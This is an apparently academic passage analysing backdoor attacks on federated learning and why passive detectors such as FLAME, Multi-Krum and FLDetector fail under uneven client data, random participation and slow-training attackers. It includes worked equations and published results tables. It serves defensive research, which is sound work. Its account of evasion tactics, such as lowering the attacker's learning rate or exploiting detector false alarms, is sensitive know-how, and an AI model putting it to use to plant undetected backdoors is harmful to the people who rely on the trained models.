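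The output layer gives a simple example of the effect on direction. Each class has a parameter there called a bias, which raises or lowers that class's score on every input. With the usual training loss (cross-entropy), one step over all of a client's data changes the bias of class $c$ by

$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,(q_c - \bar p_c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $q_c$ is the share of the client's examples with label $c$, and $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model currently gives to $c$ on those examples.

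Suppose a model early in training gives each of ten classes an average probability of 10%. Client B in the α = 0.3 rows of the earlier table has 268 frogs among 500 images, so its frog bias rises by $(0.536 - 0.1)\eta = 0.436\eta$. Suppose also that an attacker has 500 images spread evenly over the classes and replaces a quarter of them with triggered images labelled "airplane". Its airplane share becomes 32.5%, and its airplane bias rises by $0.225\eta$. Both clients raise one class at the expense of others, but the honest client does so almost twice as strongly. DeepSight checks for updates concentrated on a few output neurons, and by that measure the honest client would look more suspicious.

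The gap between $q_c$ and $\bar p_c$ shrinks as the model learns to recognise frogs, so the example applies best to early rounds. In late rounds, the difficulty is instead that updates get shorter as the global model converges, as Zhang and colleagues note, and honest and malicious updates then differ less in length.

Unequal dataset sizes make the lengths of client updates vary even when every client has the same class mix. Clients usually train for a fixed number of passes over their data, so with the same batch size, a client with 1,000 images takes twice as many steps as one with 500 and usually ends up further from the global model.

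### A fixed shift in a wider spread

Suppose a detector reduces each update to a single number. Honest clients' numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The backdoor adds 3 to the attacker's number, which otherwise varies as much as anyone else's. The server flags every number above 2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3-2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{FPR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sigma}\right)$$

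| Honest spread σ | TPR | FPR | Honest clients flagged per round, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | below 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 30.9% | 2.8 |

The attack is the same in every row, but as the spread among honest clients grows, the server misses more attacks and wrongly flags more honest clients.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At σ = 4, the server could bring the FPR back to 2.3% by raising the threshold to 8, but it would then catch only 10.6% of malicious updates. The ratio of the shift to the spread limits the detector. An attacker can lower that ratio by making a smaller shift, even if the spread stays the same. If σ stays at 1 and the threshold at 2, but the shift falls from 3 to 0.75, the TPR is again 10.6%.

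In this example, a malicious update is always more likely than an honest one to exceed the threshold. Real detectors can do worse, because a malicious update may vary less than the honest ones and stay near the middle.

### One attacker among a hundred clients

In *Coward*, Li and colleagues examined where a malicious client's updates fell in a real training run. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.3, selected ten clients per round, and had one client plant a backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger and class 0 as its target.

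They first recorded each client's number of images and its skew, measured as the standard deviation of its class counts. The malicious client had ordinary values for both, while some honest clients had extreme values for both, with a lot of data concentrated in few classes.

The malicious client's updates did not stand out. When Li and colleagues ranked all 100 clients by the average length of their updates, the malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. They also projected the last layer's weights onto their two main directions of variation. The backdoored models lay at a moderate distance in an unremarkable direction, surrounded by honest models pointing in many directions.

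Li and colleagues then counted how often each honest client was falsely flagged as malicious. Clients whose updates were longer and varied more in length from round to round were falsely flagged more often. These clients tend to have the most data or the least common data, and their contributions are the hardest for the server to replace.

The measurement shows that a backdoor can fail to stand out when client data are skewed. It covers only one level of skew, so it doesn't show that the same client would have stood out among clients with similar data. It also follows only one attacker, whose dataset happened to be typical. An attacker with one of the extreme datasets would probably have been easier to catch, for the same reason that honest clients with such datasets were falsely accused.

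### Detection rates as the data become less even

Li and colleagues varied the unevenness of the client data by testing five passive detectors at three values of α on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The attacker used a fixed spot as its trigger and trained at the same learning rate as the honest clients, 0.03. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent.

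| Dataset | α | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FoolsGold | DeepSight | RFLBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 93.5 / 34.1 | 99.0 / 33.4 | 44.0 / 44.3 | 74.0 / 60.3 | 2.5 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 62.0 / 37.6 | 69.0 / 36.8 | 47.5 / 50.3 | 66.0 / 53.2 | 1.5 / 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 57.5 / 38.1 | 62.0 / 37.5 | 60.5 / 57.2 | 57.0 / 44.8 | 1.0 / 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 98.0 / 22.4 | 97.0 / 22.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 32.6 | 12.0 / 22.6 |
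| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 96.0 / 22.7 | 95.0 / 22.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 47.8 | 11.0 / 22.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2.0 / 33.1 | 5.0 / 32.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 65.3 | 6.0 / 23.3 |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 100.0 / 22.2 | 100.0 / 22.0 | 52.0 / 39.1 | 57.0 / 45.9 | 16.0 / 22.7 |
| EMNIST | 0.6 | 98.0 / 22.4 | 97.0 / 22.3 | 35.0 / 41.7 | 56.0 / 49.4 | 11.0 / 23.1 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 9.0 / 32.3 | 9.0 / 32.1 | 40.0 / 48.2 | 49.0 / 47.0 | 1.0 / 25.1 |

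Multi-Krum and FLAME do well at α = 0.9 and much worse at 0.3. Over that range, FLAME's TPR falls from 99% to 62% on CIFAR-10, from 97% to 5% on CIFAR-100 and from 100% to 9% on EMNIST. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, both detectors still have a TPR of at least 95% at α = 0.6 but fail almost completely at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss comes between 0.9 and 0.6.

The percentages imply that Multi-Krum and FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates per round on CIFAR-10 and about three on the other two datasets, so rejecting the same number at random would catch about 40% or 30% of malicious updates. At α = 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, both detectors caught between 2% and 9%, far fewer than random rejection would. The malicious update must have been closer to the middle than most honest ones, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that malicious updates on CIFAR-10 were short and unremarkable.

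The other three detectors performed poorly even when client data were similar. Random flagging gives equal TPR and FPR, and FoolsGold's two rates on CIFAR-10 stay within about three percentage points of each other at every α. It catches more attackers when the data are less even only because it flags more clients overall. DeepSight's TPR on CIFAR-100 nearly doubles as α falls, but so does its FPR. RFLBAT's TPR is below its FPR throughout, perhaps, as Li and colleagues suggest, because it keeps only two principal components. The table is therefore stronger evidence that differing client data mislead Multi-Krum and FLAME, the two detectors that compare whole updates and reject the most distant ones, than that they mislead passive detectors in general.

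*FedBAP* (2025) reports a similar trend. On CIFAR-10, most of the defences it uses for comparison allowed more successful attacks and lost more main-task accuracy as client data became less i.i.d. The experiments measured only the finished model, not the detector's decisions, so they cannot show whether missed attackers or rejected honest clients caused the damage.

### The attacker's learning rate

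Li and Dai varied both α and the attacker's learning rate on CIFAR-10, while honest clients always trained at 0.05. A lower attacker rate makes the shift smaller. Each cell gives FLAME's TPR, then Multi-Krum's.

| Attacker's learning rate | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 0.025 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| 0.04 | 38.8 / 7.6 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 2.0 |
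| 0.055 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 5.2 | 54.4 / 24.4 |

At α = 0.2, FLAME goes from catching nothing to catching everything as the attacker's rate rises. When the attacker's rate is at most half the honest clients' rate, neither detector catches more than 1.6% at any α. At the highest attacker rate, both detectors do best on the least even data, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

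An attacker facing FLAME does much better by training slowly. At α = 0.2, the attack success rate under FLAME was 83.0% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 13.0% at 0.055. With no defence, it was 66.8% at 0.01 and 88.1% at 0.055.

FoolsGold shows the opposite trend. At α = 0.2, its TPR falls from 76.8% to 47.6% as the attacker speeds up. Li and Dai suggest that this happens because the malicious update then resembles the honest ones less, and FoolsGold penalises similarity. DeepSight's TPR peaks at 23.2%, when the attacker is slowest and the client data are most even. RFLBAT's TPR never exceeds 2%.

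Li and colleagues also tested a slower attacker in *Coward*. They halved its learning rate and replaced the spot with a faint noise pattern blended into the image, apparently keeping α at their default of 0.9. FLAME's TPR against the simplest form of the attack was then 30.5% on CIFAR-10, 7.5% on CIFAR-100 and 44.5% on EMNIST, compared with 97% to 100% before. Multi-Krum's TPR was between 5.5% and 8.5%. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's TPR fell further than it had when α was lowered from 0.9 to 0.3. The lower learning rate may not account for the whole fall, since the trigger also changed.

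In both sets of experiments, Multi-Krum and FLAME usually missed an attacker who trained at half the honest clients' rate, even when the data were only mildly uneven. But FLAME caught 98% of the updates from a Chameleon attack on EMNIST.

Li and colleagues' results for FLAME on CIFAR-10 conflict with Li and Dai's when the attacker trains at about the honest rate. The two sets of results can be compared using the ratio of the attacker's rate to the honest one. When client data are most uneven, Li and colleagues report 62% at a ratio of 1.0, which fits between Li and Dai's 38.8% at 0.8 and 100% at 1.1. At α = 0.9, however, Li and colleagues report 99% at a ratio of 1.0, while Li and Dai report only 54.4% at 1.1, where the attacker should have been easier to see.

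Neither paper explains the difference, but one possible cause is chance in how the data were drawn. Although each result covers 200 or 250 rounds, it follows a single attacker with a single dataset. When experimenters change α, they draw new datasets for every client, including the attacker. If the attacker happens to get a large or lopsided dataset, its updates will stand out for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Both tables give one value per setting, with no spread over repeated draws, so readers cannot separate the effect of α from chance.

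Implementation may also matter. At α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 with roughly equal learning rates, DeepSight flagged 60.3% of honest updates in Li and colleagues' tests and 5.3% in Li and Dai's. The gap is too large for both to have run the same detector under the same conditions. Both papers also propose proactive methods and use the passive detectors as baselines to beat, so the researchers had little reason to tune those detectors.

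Together, the results support the ratio in the one-dimensional example. These detectors work when the attacker's shift is large compared with the honest spread, and both the shift and the spread can change. Uneven data can hide an attacker that even data would have exposed, as on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST. But a server can't rely on Multi-Krum or FLAME at any value of α, because an attacker who trains slowly enough evades them on the most even data that either paper tested. Li and Dai's 100% at α = 0.2 is an exception to Ye and colleagues' rule. FLAME rejected a third of the honest updates in that test, which shows that they were scattered, but the malicious ones were even further out.

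### Similar clients may be easier to backdoor

Uneven data may also make a backdoor harder to plant. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedLSG*, tested this on graph data, where relations such as citations link items such as scientific papers. They divided each of four graphs among clients in two ways, giving the clients either similar samples or different communities of closely linked items. In their standard set-up, 60% of the clients were malicious.

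With no defence, the attack succeeded more often on all four graphs when client data were i.i.d. than when they were not. The rates were 90.0% against 83.3% on Flickr, 99.8% against 95.2% on Pubmed and 99.9% against 95.4% on Ogb-arxiv. The difference on Citeseer was under one percentage point, too small to matter much. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to clients with similar data being more easily influenced by poisoned updates, while diverse data partly interfere with those updates.

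Li and Dai don't discuss this, but their figures for undefended image models are consistent with it. At the lowest learning rate, the attack success rate was 66.8% at α = 0.2, 74.6% at 0.5 and 84.5% at 0.9. It was also lowest at α = 0.2 for each of the other three learning rates.

This doesn't contradict the results on detection. Uneven data could hinder both the attacker and the detector, which may be why *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), an experimental study of data heterogeneity and backdoor attacks, has a question for a title. The balance can also change once a defence is running. With Zhou and colleagues' own defence, the attack on Pubmed succeeded 8.8% of the time in the i.i.d. case and 42.3% in the other, while on Ogb-arxiv the i.i.d. case remained the worse one, at 38.4% against 30.2%. (Their main results give 32.3% instead of 42.3% for Pubmed, which leaves the order unchanged.)

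Uneven data gives little protection to a server that relies on passive detection. When FLAME missed every malicious update in Li and Dai's tests, the final attack success rate was 83.0% at α = 0.2 and 89.3% at α = 0.9.

### When filtering is worse than doing nothing

Rejecting four honest clients out of ten not only raises a missed attacker's weight from 1/10 to 1/6 but also removes some of the training that would have counteracted the backdoor. Suppose the malicious update moves the model 6 units towards the backdoor and each honest update moves it 0.5 units back. Averaging all ten gives

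$$\frac{6 - 9 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.15$$

and averaging the attacker with the five remaining honest clients gives

$$\frac{6 - 5 \times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.58$$

The backdoor advances almost four times as fast, although the attacker's weight has risen by only two-thirds.

A detector that sometimes catches the attacker can still be worse than none. If the server rejects $r$ of $n$ updates in every round and the detector catches the single attacker with probability $p$, the attacker's average weight is

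$$\frac{1-p}{n-r}$$

The attacker's average weight is below $1/n$ only if $p$ is greater than $r/n$, the rate at which random rejection would catch the attacker. So any filter that performs worse than chance gives the attacker more influence than plain averaging. FLAME's 5% detection rate on CIFAR-100, with about three rejections per round, gives the attacker an average weight of 0.136 instead of 0.100.

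These calculations give every client equal weight, as Li and Dai do. Weighting by dataset size can make false accusations more damaging, because the clients most exposed to them tend to have a lot of data. In the first worked example of federated averaging, client 5 had 500 of the 5,000 examples and so a weight of 10%. If client 5 is the attacker and the server wrongly rejects the four largest clients, 2,300 examples remain and the attacker's weight rises to 21.7%.

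Li and Dai's main tests on CIFAR-10, which cover 48 combinations of training method, trigger type and starting round, show how common the problem is. All used α = 0.2 and one attacker. FLAME never caught more than 5.2% of the malicious updates, and in 40 of the 48 cases the backdoor was more successful with FLAME than with no defence. Six of the other eight cases were attacks that began at round 400, when the model was still far from converged. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose from 43.2% with no defence to 97.3% with FLAME. FLAME's clipping and noise did not make up for the lost honest updates.

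DeepSight's results suggest that the damage comes from false alarms as well as missed attacks. FLAME raised the success rate of the pixel-pattern attack from 78.3% to 88.1%. Against the same attack, DeepSight also missed 94% of malicious updates, but it rejected only 6.1% of honest ones, and the success rate fell to 44.7%.

A detector can do better than chance and still fail to stop the backdoor. At α = 0.9 and the highest learning rate, FLAME caught 54.4% of malicious updates while rejecting about four of the ten clients per round. This reduced the attacker's average weight to 0.076, but the attack still succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% without a defence. The attacker took part in 250 consecutive rounds, and the hundred or so malicious updates that FLAME accepted were enough to implant the backdoor.

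## What does random participation add to the problem?

In *Coward*, Li and colleagues attribute the failures of passive detectors to random participation as well as uneven data. Their tests vary the data but always draw 10 of 100 clients per round, so the effect of random participation has to be inferred from how each detector works. Random participation changes which clients the server compares an update against. It also leaves the server with few earlier updates from any one client and makes the number of attackers vary from round to round.

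### A new comparison group every round

A client that takes part in two rounds meets mostly different clients the second time. An average of 0.8 of the nine other clients in the first round are also in the second.

Suppose 20 of the 100 clients hold mostly frog images. When one of them takes part in a round, it is the only such client 13% of the time, and at least three others take part with it 23% of the time. Its data and training are the same in both cases, but a detector that looks for distant updates is more likely to flag it when it is alone.

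Random participation makes false alarms less predictable, but not necessarily more frequent. FLAME rejected about four of ten updates in most of the tests above, whichever ten clients were present. If the same ten clients took part in every round, FLAME would keep rejecting the same unusual ones, whereas drawing a new group each round spreads the rejections out. The server can no longer use a fixed threshold, however, because a distance that is normal in one round can be extreme in the next.

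Random selection of clients also affects the global model. If clients' departures from the common direction have standard deviation σ in some parameter, the average departure of ten clients drawn at random from 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.3σ. If all 100 took part, the departures would cancel. Each new global model therefore leans towards the data of the clients that trained last.

### FLDetector: a client against its own past

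If the other clients are a poor basis for comparison, the server can compare a client with its own earlier behaviour. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that an honest client's updates follow from its data and the global model, so the server should be able to predict each update from the previous one. Updates that an attacker makes up should be harder to predict.

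In the simplified setting, client $i$ takes one training step in round $t$ and returns the gradient $g_i^t$ of its error. The server averages this gradient with those from the other clients and subtracts the average from the model. FLDetector works as follows in each round.

1. Estimate the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes when the parameters change. The server infers it from the changes in the global model and in the average update over the last $N$ rounds, using a standard method called L-BFGS. To save computation it makes one estimate, $\hat H^t$, for all clients.
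2. Predict each client's update from its previous one and the movement of the global model:

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the predicted and the received update. A client's suspicion score is the average of these distances over the last $N$ rounds.
4. Use the Gap statistic, a test for the number of clusters in a set of values, to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, split them into two with k-means and treat the group with the higher average as malicious.

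The server then stops training, removes the flagged clients and starts again with the rest.

FLDetector exposes an attacker who tampers with the update after training, for instance by enlarging it. It has much less evidence against an attacker who trains normally on a fixed dataset that includes triggered images. The gradient on that dataset also changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the same formula should predict it about as well as an honest client's. A vanilla backdoor could therefore escape detection even if every client took part in every round.

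### What absence does to the prediction

The formula needs the client's update from the previous round. If 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, a client has a 1% chance of taking part in any two consecutive rounds. Over 200 rounds it appears about 20 times, and only about two of those appearances come in the round right after another. The average gap between appearances is ten rounds, and 12% of gaps are longer than 20.

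Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 0.50 and moves 0.04 towards 1 each round. An honest client's gradient is $3(w-1)$, so its true Hessian is 3, while the server's estimate for all clients is 2. An attacker has the same data but multiplies its update by ten.

| Client | Previous update | Prediction | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, present last round | −1.50 | −1.42 | −1.38 | 0.04 |
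| Attacker, present last round | −15.00 | −14.92 | −13.80 | 1.12 |
| Honest, back after ten rounds, formula unchanged | −1.50 | −1.42 | −0.30 | 1.12 |
| Honest, back after ten rounds, formula covers the whole gap | −1.50 | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

If the server plugs the old update into the unchanged formula, the honest client looks exactly as suspicious as the attacker. The server can do better by using the model's whole movement since the client last took part, from 0.50 to 0.90. The error is then the difference between the two Hessians times the distance the model has moved, which is still ten times the error for a client that took part in every round.

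Drawing clients at random also corrupts the Hessian estimate. L-BFGS treats every change in the average update as a result of the model's movement, but part of the change comes from averaging over different clients. In the example, a step of 0.04 should change the average gradient by 0.08. If clients' gradients have a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing one random group of ten with another typically changes the average by about 0.21. A single pair of rounds could then give an estimate anywhere between −3.3 and 7.3, compared with the true value of 2.

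Averaging over a window was meant to smooth out such errors. *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on another defence, re-implements FLDetector with a window of ten rounds. If a random 10% of clients took part in each round, 35% of clients would miss all ten rounds and another 39% would appear only once. Collecting ten prediction errors for one client would take about 110 rounds.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023), which also compares clients with their own past, has the server store each client's last model and use the latest global model as the reference if the stored one is too old. This keeps the method running, but comparing a client with the global model measures how far its update moved. Uneven data distort that distance, so a returning client with unusual data may look suspicious again.

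*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often fails to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to non-i.i.d. data. It is unclear how much client absences further reduce its accuracy, if at all.

### Thin histories in FoolsGold

FoolsGold's accumulated histories need no update from the round before, and a client that has appeared twice as often as another gains no advantage from its longer total. What suffers is the cancellation of noise. Suppose each sybil's update consists of a shared direction of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. After $m$ appearances each, the cosine similarity of two sybils' histories is roughly

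$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + 9m} = \frac{m}{m+9}$$

After 100 rounds in which every client participates, the similarity is 0.92. If only 10% of clients participate in each round, each sybil has appeared about ten times by then, and the similarity is only 0.53.

Changes in the global model between rounds add a different error. Early updates are usually larger than late ones, so they dominate the sum of a client's updates. Two honest clients that both took part in early rounds may look alike because they trained when the whole model was changing in the same direction. Two sybils that took part at different stages may look less alike than their shared aim would suggest.

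Two particular clients are in the same round only about once in 110 rounds. If the server compares the histories of only the clients present, it has nothing to match a sybil with when that sybil arrives without other sybils. Comparing it with the stored histories of absent clients avoids this, but a sybil taking part for the first time still has only one noisy update to compare.

A server could instead keep a history of the global model, which exists in every round regardless of which clients participate. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SafeFL. The server records the global models from the early rounds and constructs synthetic examples that would train a model along a similar path. It then flags clients whose models have unusually high error on those examples. To keep attackers' updates out of the recorded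 models, SafeFL clusters the updates in each early round and uses only the largest cluster. This assumes that most clients in the round are honest, which may not be true when they are drawn at random.

### When attackers outnumber honest clients

If $M$ of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, the number $X$ of malicious clients in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

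$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{100-M}{10-x}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The columns below correspond to different assumptions. Krum's condition allows at most three attackers among ten, so four is too many. With five attackers there is no honest majority, and with six the attackers are the majority.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Four or more in a round | Five or more | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
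| 10 | 0.8% | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 30 | 34.6% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 84.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, they make up a majority of those sampled in about one round in 31,000. If 30 are malicious, this happens about eight times in 200 rounds, even though 70% of all clients are honest. In those rounds, if six malicious updates are close enough together, FLAME can accept them as its cluster and discard the honest updates as outliers.

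With 30 malicious clients, the 13.8% of rounds without an honest majority contain about 25% of all malicious updates. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by having every client take part in every round, because all the aggregation rules it tests assume that fewer than half of the updates are malicious.

Larger rounds make a malicious majority less likely. If the server draws 100 clients from a very large population in which 30% are malicious, attackers form a majority only about once in 110,000 rounds. But larger rounds are also more likely to include at least one attacker. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, the chance is 42% when the server draws ten. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives 68% for a draw of twenty.

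FLDetector and FoolsGold rely on client histories, but they would have almost none to use in the mobile system that Sun and colleagues describe. That system has ten million clients and uses up to 1,000 per round, so a client would take part at most once in 10,000 rounds on average. Most clients would never return during a training run of ordinary length.

### Coordinated and uncoordinated attackers

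Li and colleagues tested rounds with many attackers on CIFAR-10. In the uniform attack, all attackers plant the same backdoor, and in the distributed attack (DBA), each plants part of a common trigger. In the non-cooperative attack (NBA), they use different triggers and target labels. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent.

| Attack | Malicious | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FoolsGold | DeepSight | RFLBAT |
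|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30% | 100.0 / 71.4 | 100.0 / 14.3 | 100.0 / 34.2 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 39.4 / 22.5 |
| Uniform | 50% | 3.0 / 97.0 | 21.5 / 57.3 | 100.0 / 27.1 | 1.1 / 24.0 | 31.3 / 0.0 |
| Uniform | 70% | 29.0 / 98.9 | 31.3 / 57.8 | 100.0 / 12.8 | 2.4 / 54.8 | 14.3 / 11.8 |
| DBA | 30% | 100.0 / 57.4 | 100.0 / 14.3 | 100.0 / 32.9 | 5.6 / 12.4 | 28.0 / 15.4 |
| DBA | 50% | 22.8 / 77.2 | 60.5 / 18.9 | 100.0 / 26.7 | 2.9 / 20.1 | 29.2 / 0.0 |
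| DBA | 70% | 31.1 / 94.1 | 42.0 / 34.8 | 100.0 / 12.8 | 3.4 / 44.7 | 9.5 / 2.8 |
| NBA | 30% | 100.0 / 57.1 | 55.2 / 18.9 | 37.5 / 48.4 | 2.8 / 31.2 | 78.5 / 70.8 |
| NBA | 50% | 63.7 / 36.3 | 19.2 / 40.6 | 33.3 / 54.6 | 1.4 / 48.1 | 16.5 / 15.8 |
| NBA | 70% | 36.9 / 80.7 | 10.6 / 74.8 | 23.4 / 62.7 | 1.3 / 78.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

FoolsGold catches every coordinated attacker at every attacker share, as its design would suggest. The attack success rate stays near 10%, about what a clean model would give if a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. Against uncoordinated attackers, it flags 23% to 38% of malicious updates and a larger share of honest ones, and the backdoors succeed at least 88.6% of the time.

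Under the uniform attack with 50% attackers, Multi-Krum separated the malicious updates from the honest ones nearly every time but kept the malicious ones, because they were closer together. The attack success rate was 98.4%, up from 10.0% with 30% attackers. When 50% were attackers but had different aims, their updates were less alike, and Multi-Krum caught 63.7% of them.

Li and colleagues don't say whether 30% means three attackers in each round or 30 among the 100 clients. FLAME's results indicate three in each round, because FLAME can reject at most four of ten updates. If clients were drawn at random from a pool with 30 attackers, about 28 of 200 rounds would include five or more, and FLAME could not have caught 100% of them.

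Random drawing would therefore make FLAME's result worse. A rough estimate assumes that FLAME catches every attacker in rounds with four or fewer, but only 21.5% of them in rounds with five or more, the rate from the uniform test at 50%. With 30 malicious clients among the 100, its TPR would then fall from 100% to about 81%.

### An attacker who never misses a round

The single-attacker tests also don't leave the attacker's participation to chance. Li and Dai state that the attacker takes part in every round from the start of the poisoning to its end. *Coward* doesn't state this, but it follows Li and Dai's settings wherever it gives none of its own, and its percentages are consistent with an attacker who takes part in every round. RFLBAT's TPR of 1.0% on CIFAR-10 requires at least about 100 malicious updates. A client drawn at random would send about 20 in 200 rounds, and catching one of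 them would give a TPR of 5%.

An honest random draw would almost never select the same client 250 times in a row, and a server that makes the draw itself could detect such a client by counting how often it appears. The set-up can approximate an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients, because an average of one of those ten would be selected per round. But under a random draw, 33% of rounds would include none of the attacker's clients, 41% would include one and 26% would include two or more. The attacker's updates would also be spread over ten clients' histories.

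Detectors such as FLAME and Multi-Krum judge each round separately, so tests with an attacker in every round still measure how often they catch a malicious update when one is present. The rate might differ for an occasional attacker, because a constant attacker soon has less to change in a global model that already contains much of the backdoor. The tests don't measure how often these detectors raise false alarms in attacker-free rounds, which affects how far an alarm can be trusted.

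The attack success rates are harder to transfer to random participation. A malicious client drawn at random would contribute about 25 malicious updates in 250 rounds instead of 250, and honest training in between can weaken the backdoor. The 78.3% success rate that Li and Dai report without a defence therefore applies to an attacker that participates far more often than one ordinary client could.

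FoolsGold's rates transfer least well. In Li and Dai's single-attacker tests, the attacker's history grows by 250 updates while an average honest client's grows by about 23, so the attacker has the least noisy history. Some simulations have the opposite fault, because they mix honest and malicious updates in a single client's history. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* notes that its set-up in Flower fixes the proportion of malicious clients but not their identities, so a client can be honest in one round and malicious in another.

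The supplement to *Coward* compares full and random participation, but for the server's planted task, not a passive detector. When the same ten clients took part in every round, the nine honest ones consistently had high accuracy on that task. When the server drew 10 of 100 clients at random, accuracy varied between honest clients and over time, though it mostly stayed above 50%. The total number of clients also changed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of random selection from that of dividing the data among more clients.

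## Can passive detectors be corrected for differing data?

Detectors such as Multi-Krum and FLAME compare whole updates, so they cannot separate a client's own departure $d_k$ from an attacker's shift $b$. Since 2024, researchers have designed passive detectors that narrow this comparison. One approach compares each client only with others that hold similar data, so that their departures are alike. Other approaches use a feature of the update that $b$ changes more than $d_k$ does. None of these detectors alters the global model or needs clean data on the server, but each adds an assumption about the clients, the attack or the model.

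### Comparing clients that hold the same classes

A server that knew each client's class mix could compare clients who photograph frogs with one another, and would be less likely to mistake frogs for a backdoor. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, estimate the class mix from the output layer, where training on many frogs raises the frog neuron's bias. The neuron's weights change in a similar way. For each class $c$, the server adds up the changes to all the weights leading into that class's neuron. For one training step this gives, apart from a constant factor,

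$$I_c = \sum_j (y_{jc} - p_{jc}) \sum_t o_{jt}$$

where $y_{jc}$ is 1 if the client's example $j$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, $p_{jc}$ is the probability that the model gives to $c$, and $o_{jt}$ are the inputs to the output layer. In most image networks these inputs are never negative, so each example raises the total for its own class and lowers it for every other class. A high $I_c$ therefore points to many examples of class $c$. Jiang and colleagues show one client with 1,200 images for which the estimated counts nearly match the true ones. The signal should fade as training goes on, because $p_{jc}$ approaches $y_{jc}$ for every example the model has learned.

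BoBa then works as follows in each round.

1. For each client, mark the classes of which it seems to have enough examples. What counts as enough depends on the dataset.
2. Form one cluster per class from the clients marked for it. A client can belong to several clusters.
3. Remove clients from clusters until no cluster exceeds a set size and no client belongs to more than a set number of clusters. This makes it harder for colluding attackers to fill a cluster or to appear in all of them.
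4. In each cluster, find every client's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. A client gets a vote each time it is another client's nearest neighbour.
5. Scale all updates to the same length and average them, giving a client with $K_i$ votes the weight

$$T_i = \frac{e^{K_i}}{\sum_j e^{K_j}}$$

If 50 images of a class are enough to place a client in that class's cluster, then in the α = 0.3 rows of the earlier table, client A belongs to the car, dog and horse clusters, B to airplane, bird, frog and ship, and C to cat, dog and ship. The server compares A with C because both have dog images, and B with C because both have ship images, but it never compares A with B. An attacker who labels triggered images "airplane" appears to have airplane images, so the server compares it with clients that actually have them.

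Jiang and colleagues drew 10 of 50 clients per round, and on average a quarter of those drawn were malicious. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at most 0.9%, compared with 10% to 98% without a defence. They claim less than 0.1% in their abstract, but several of their own results exceed that. They report no TPR or FPR, because BoBa weights clients instead of rejecting them. But four extra votes multiply a client's weight by 55, so an honest client with few votes loses almost all its influence.

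The test was also milder than the name "fully non-i.i.d." suggests. Jiang and colleagues sorted the images by label, cut them into 1,000 shards and gave each client 20. If they assigned the shards at random, a client would have images from almost nine of the ten classes on average, and the class shares would vary about as much as at α = 1.9. Their illustration shows clients with five to seven classes, which is less even than that but probably still much more even than at α = 0.3.

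BoBa's clustering would work poorly on very uneven data, because it limits every cluster to the size of the smallest one. Suppose ten clients each have enough images of about a third of the classes, as A, B and C do. In about two-thirds of rounds, at least one class would have at most one client with enough images, so every cluster would be limited to one client at most and there would be no clients to compare. The server could require fewer images, but the clients in a cluster would then be less alike.

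BoBa also assumes that clients' data differ in the share of each label. It would therefore treat data from two hospitals with the same share of each diagnosis as alike, even if the hospitals used different scanners.

### Checking direction and signs

AlignIns (CVPR 2025) checks an update's overall direction and the signs of its largest parameters. FedDAB, by Zhang and colleagues, uses similar checks.

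1. For each client, calculate the average cosine similarity between its update and all the others.
2. For each parameter, find the sign that most updates have, counting the majority signs of several earlier rounds as extra votes.
3. Take the parameters that the client changed most, and calculate the share whose signs match the majority.
4. Standardise both scores across the clients and reject any client whose result is too extreme on either.

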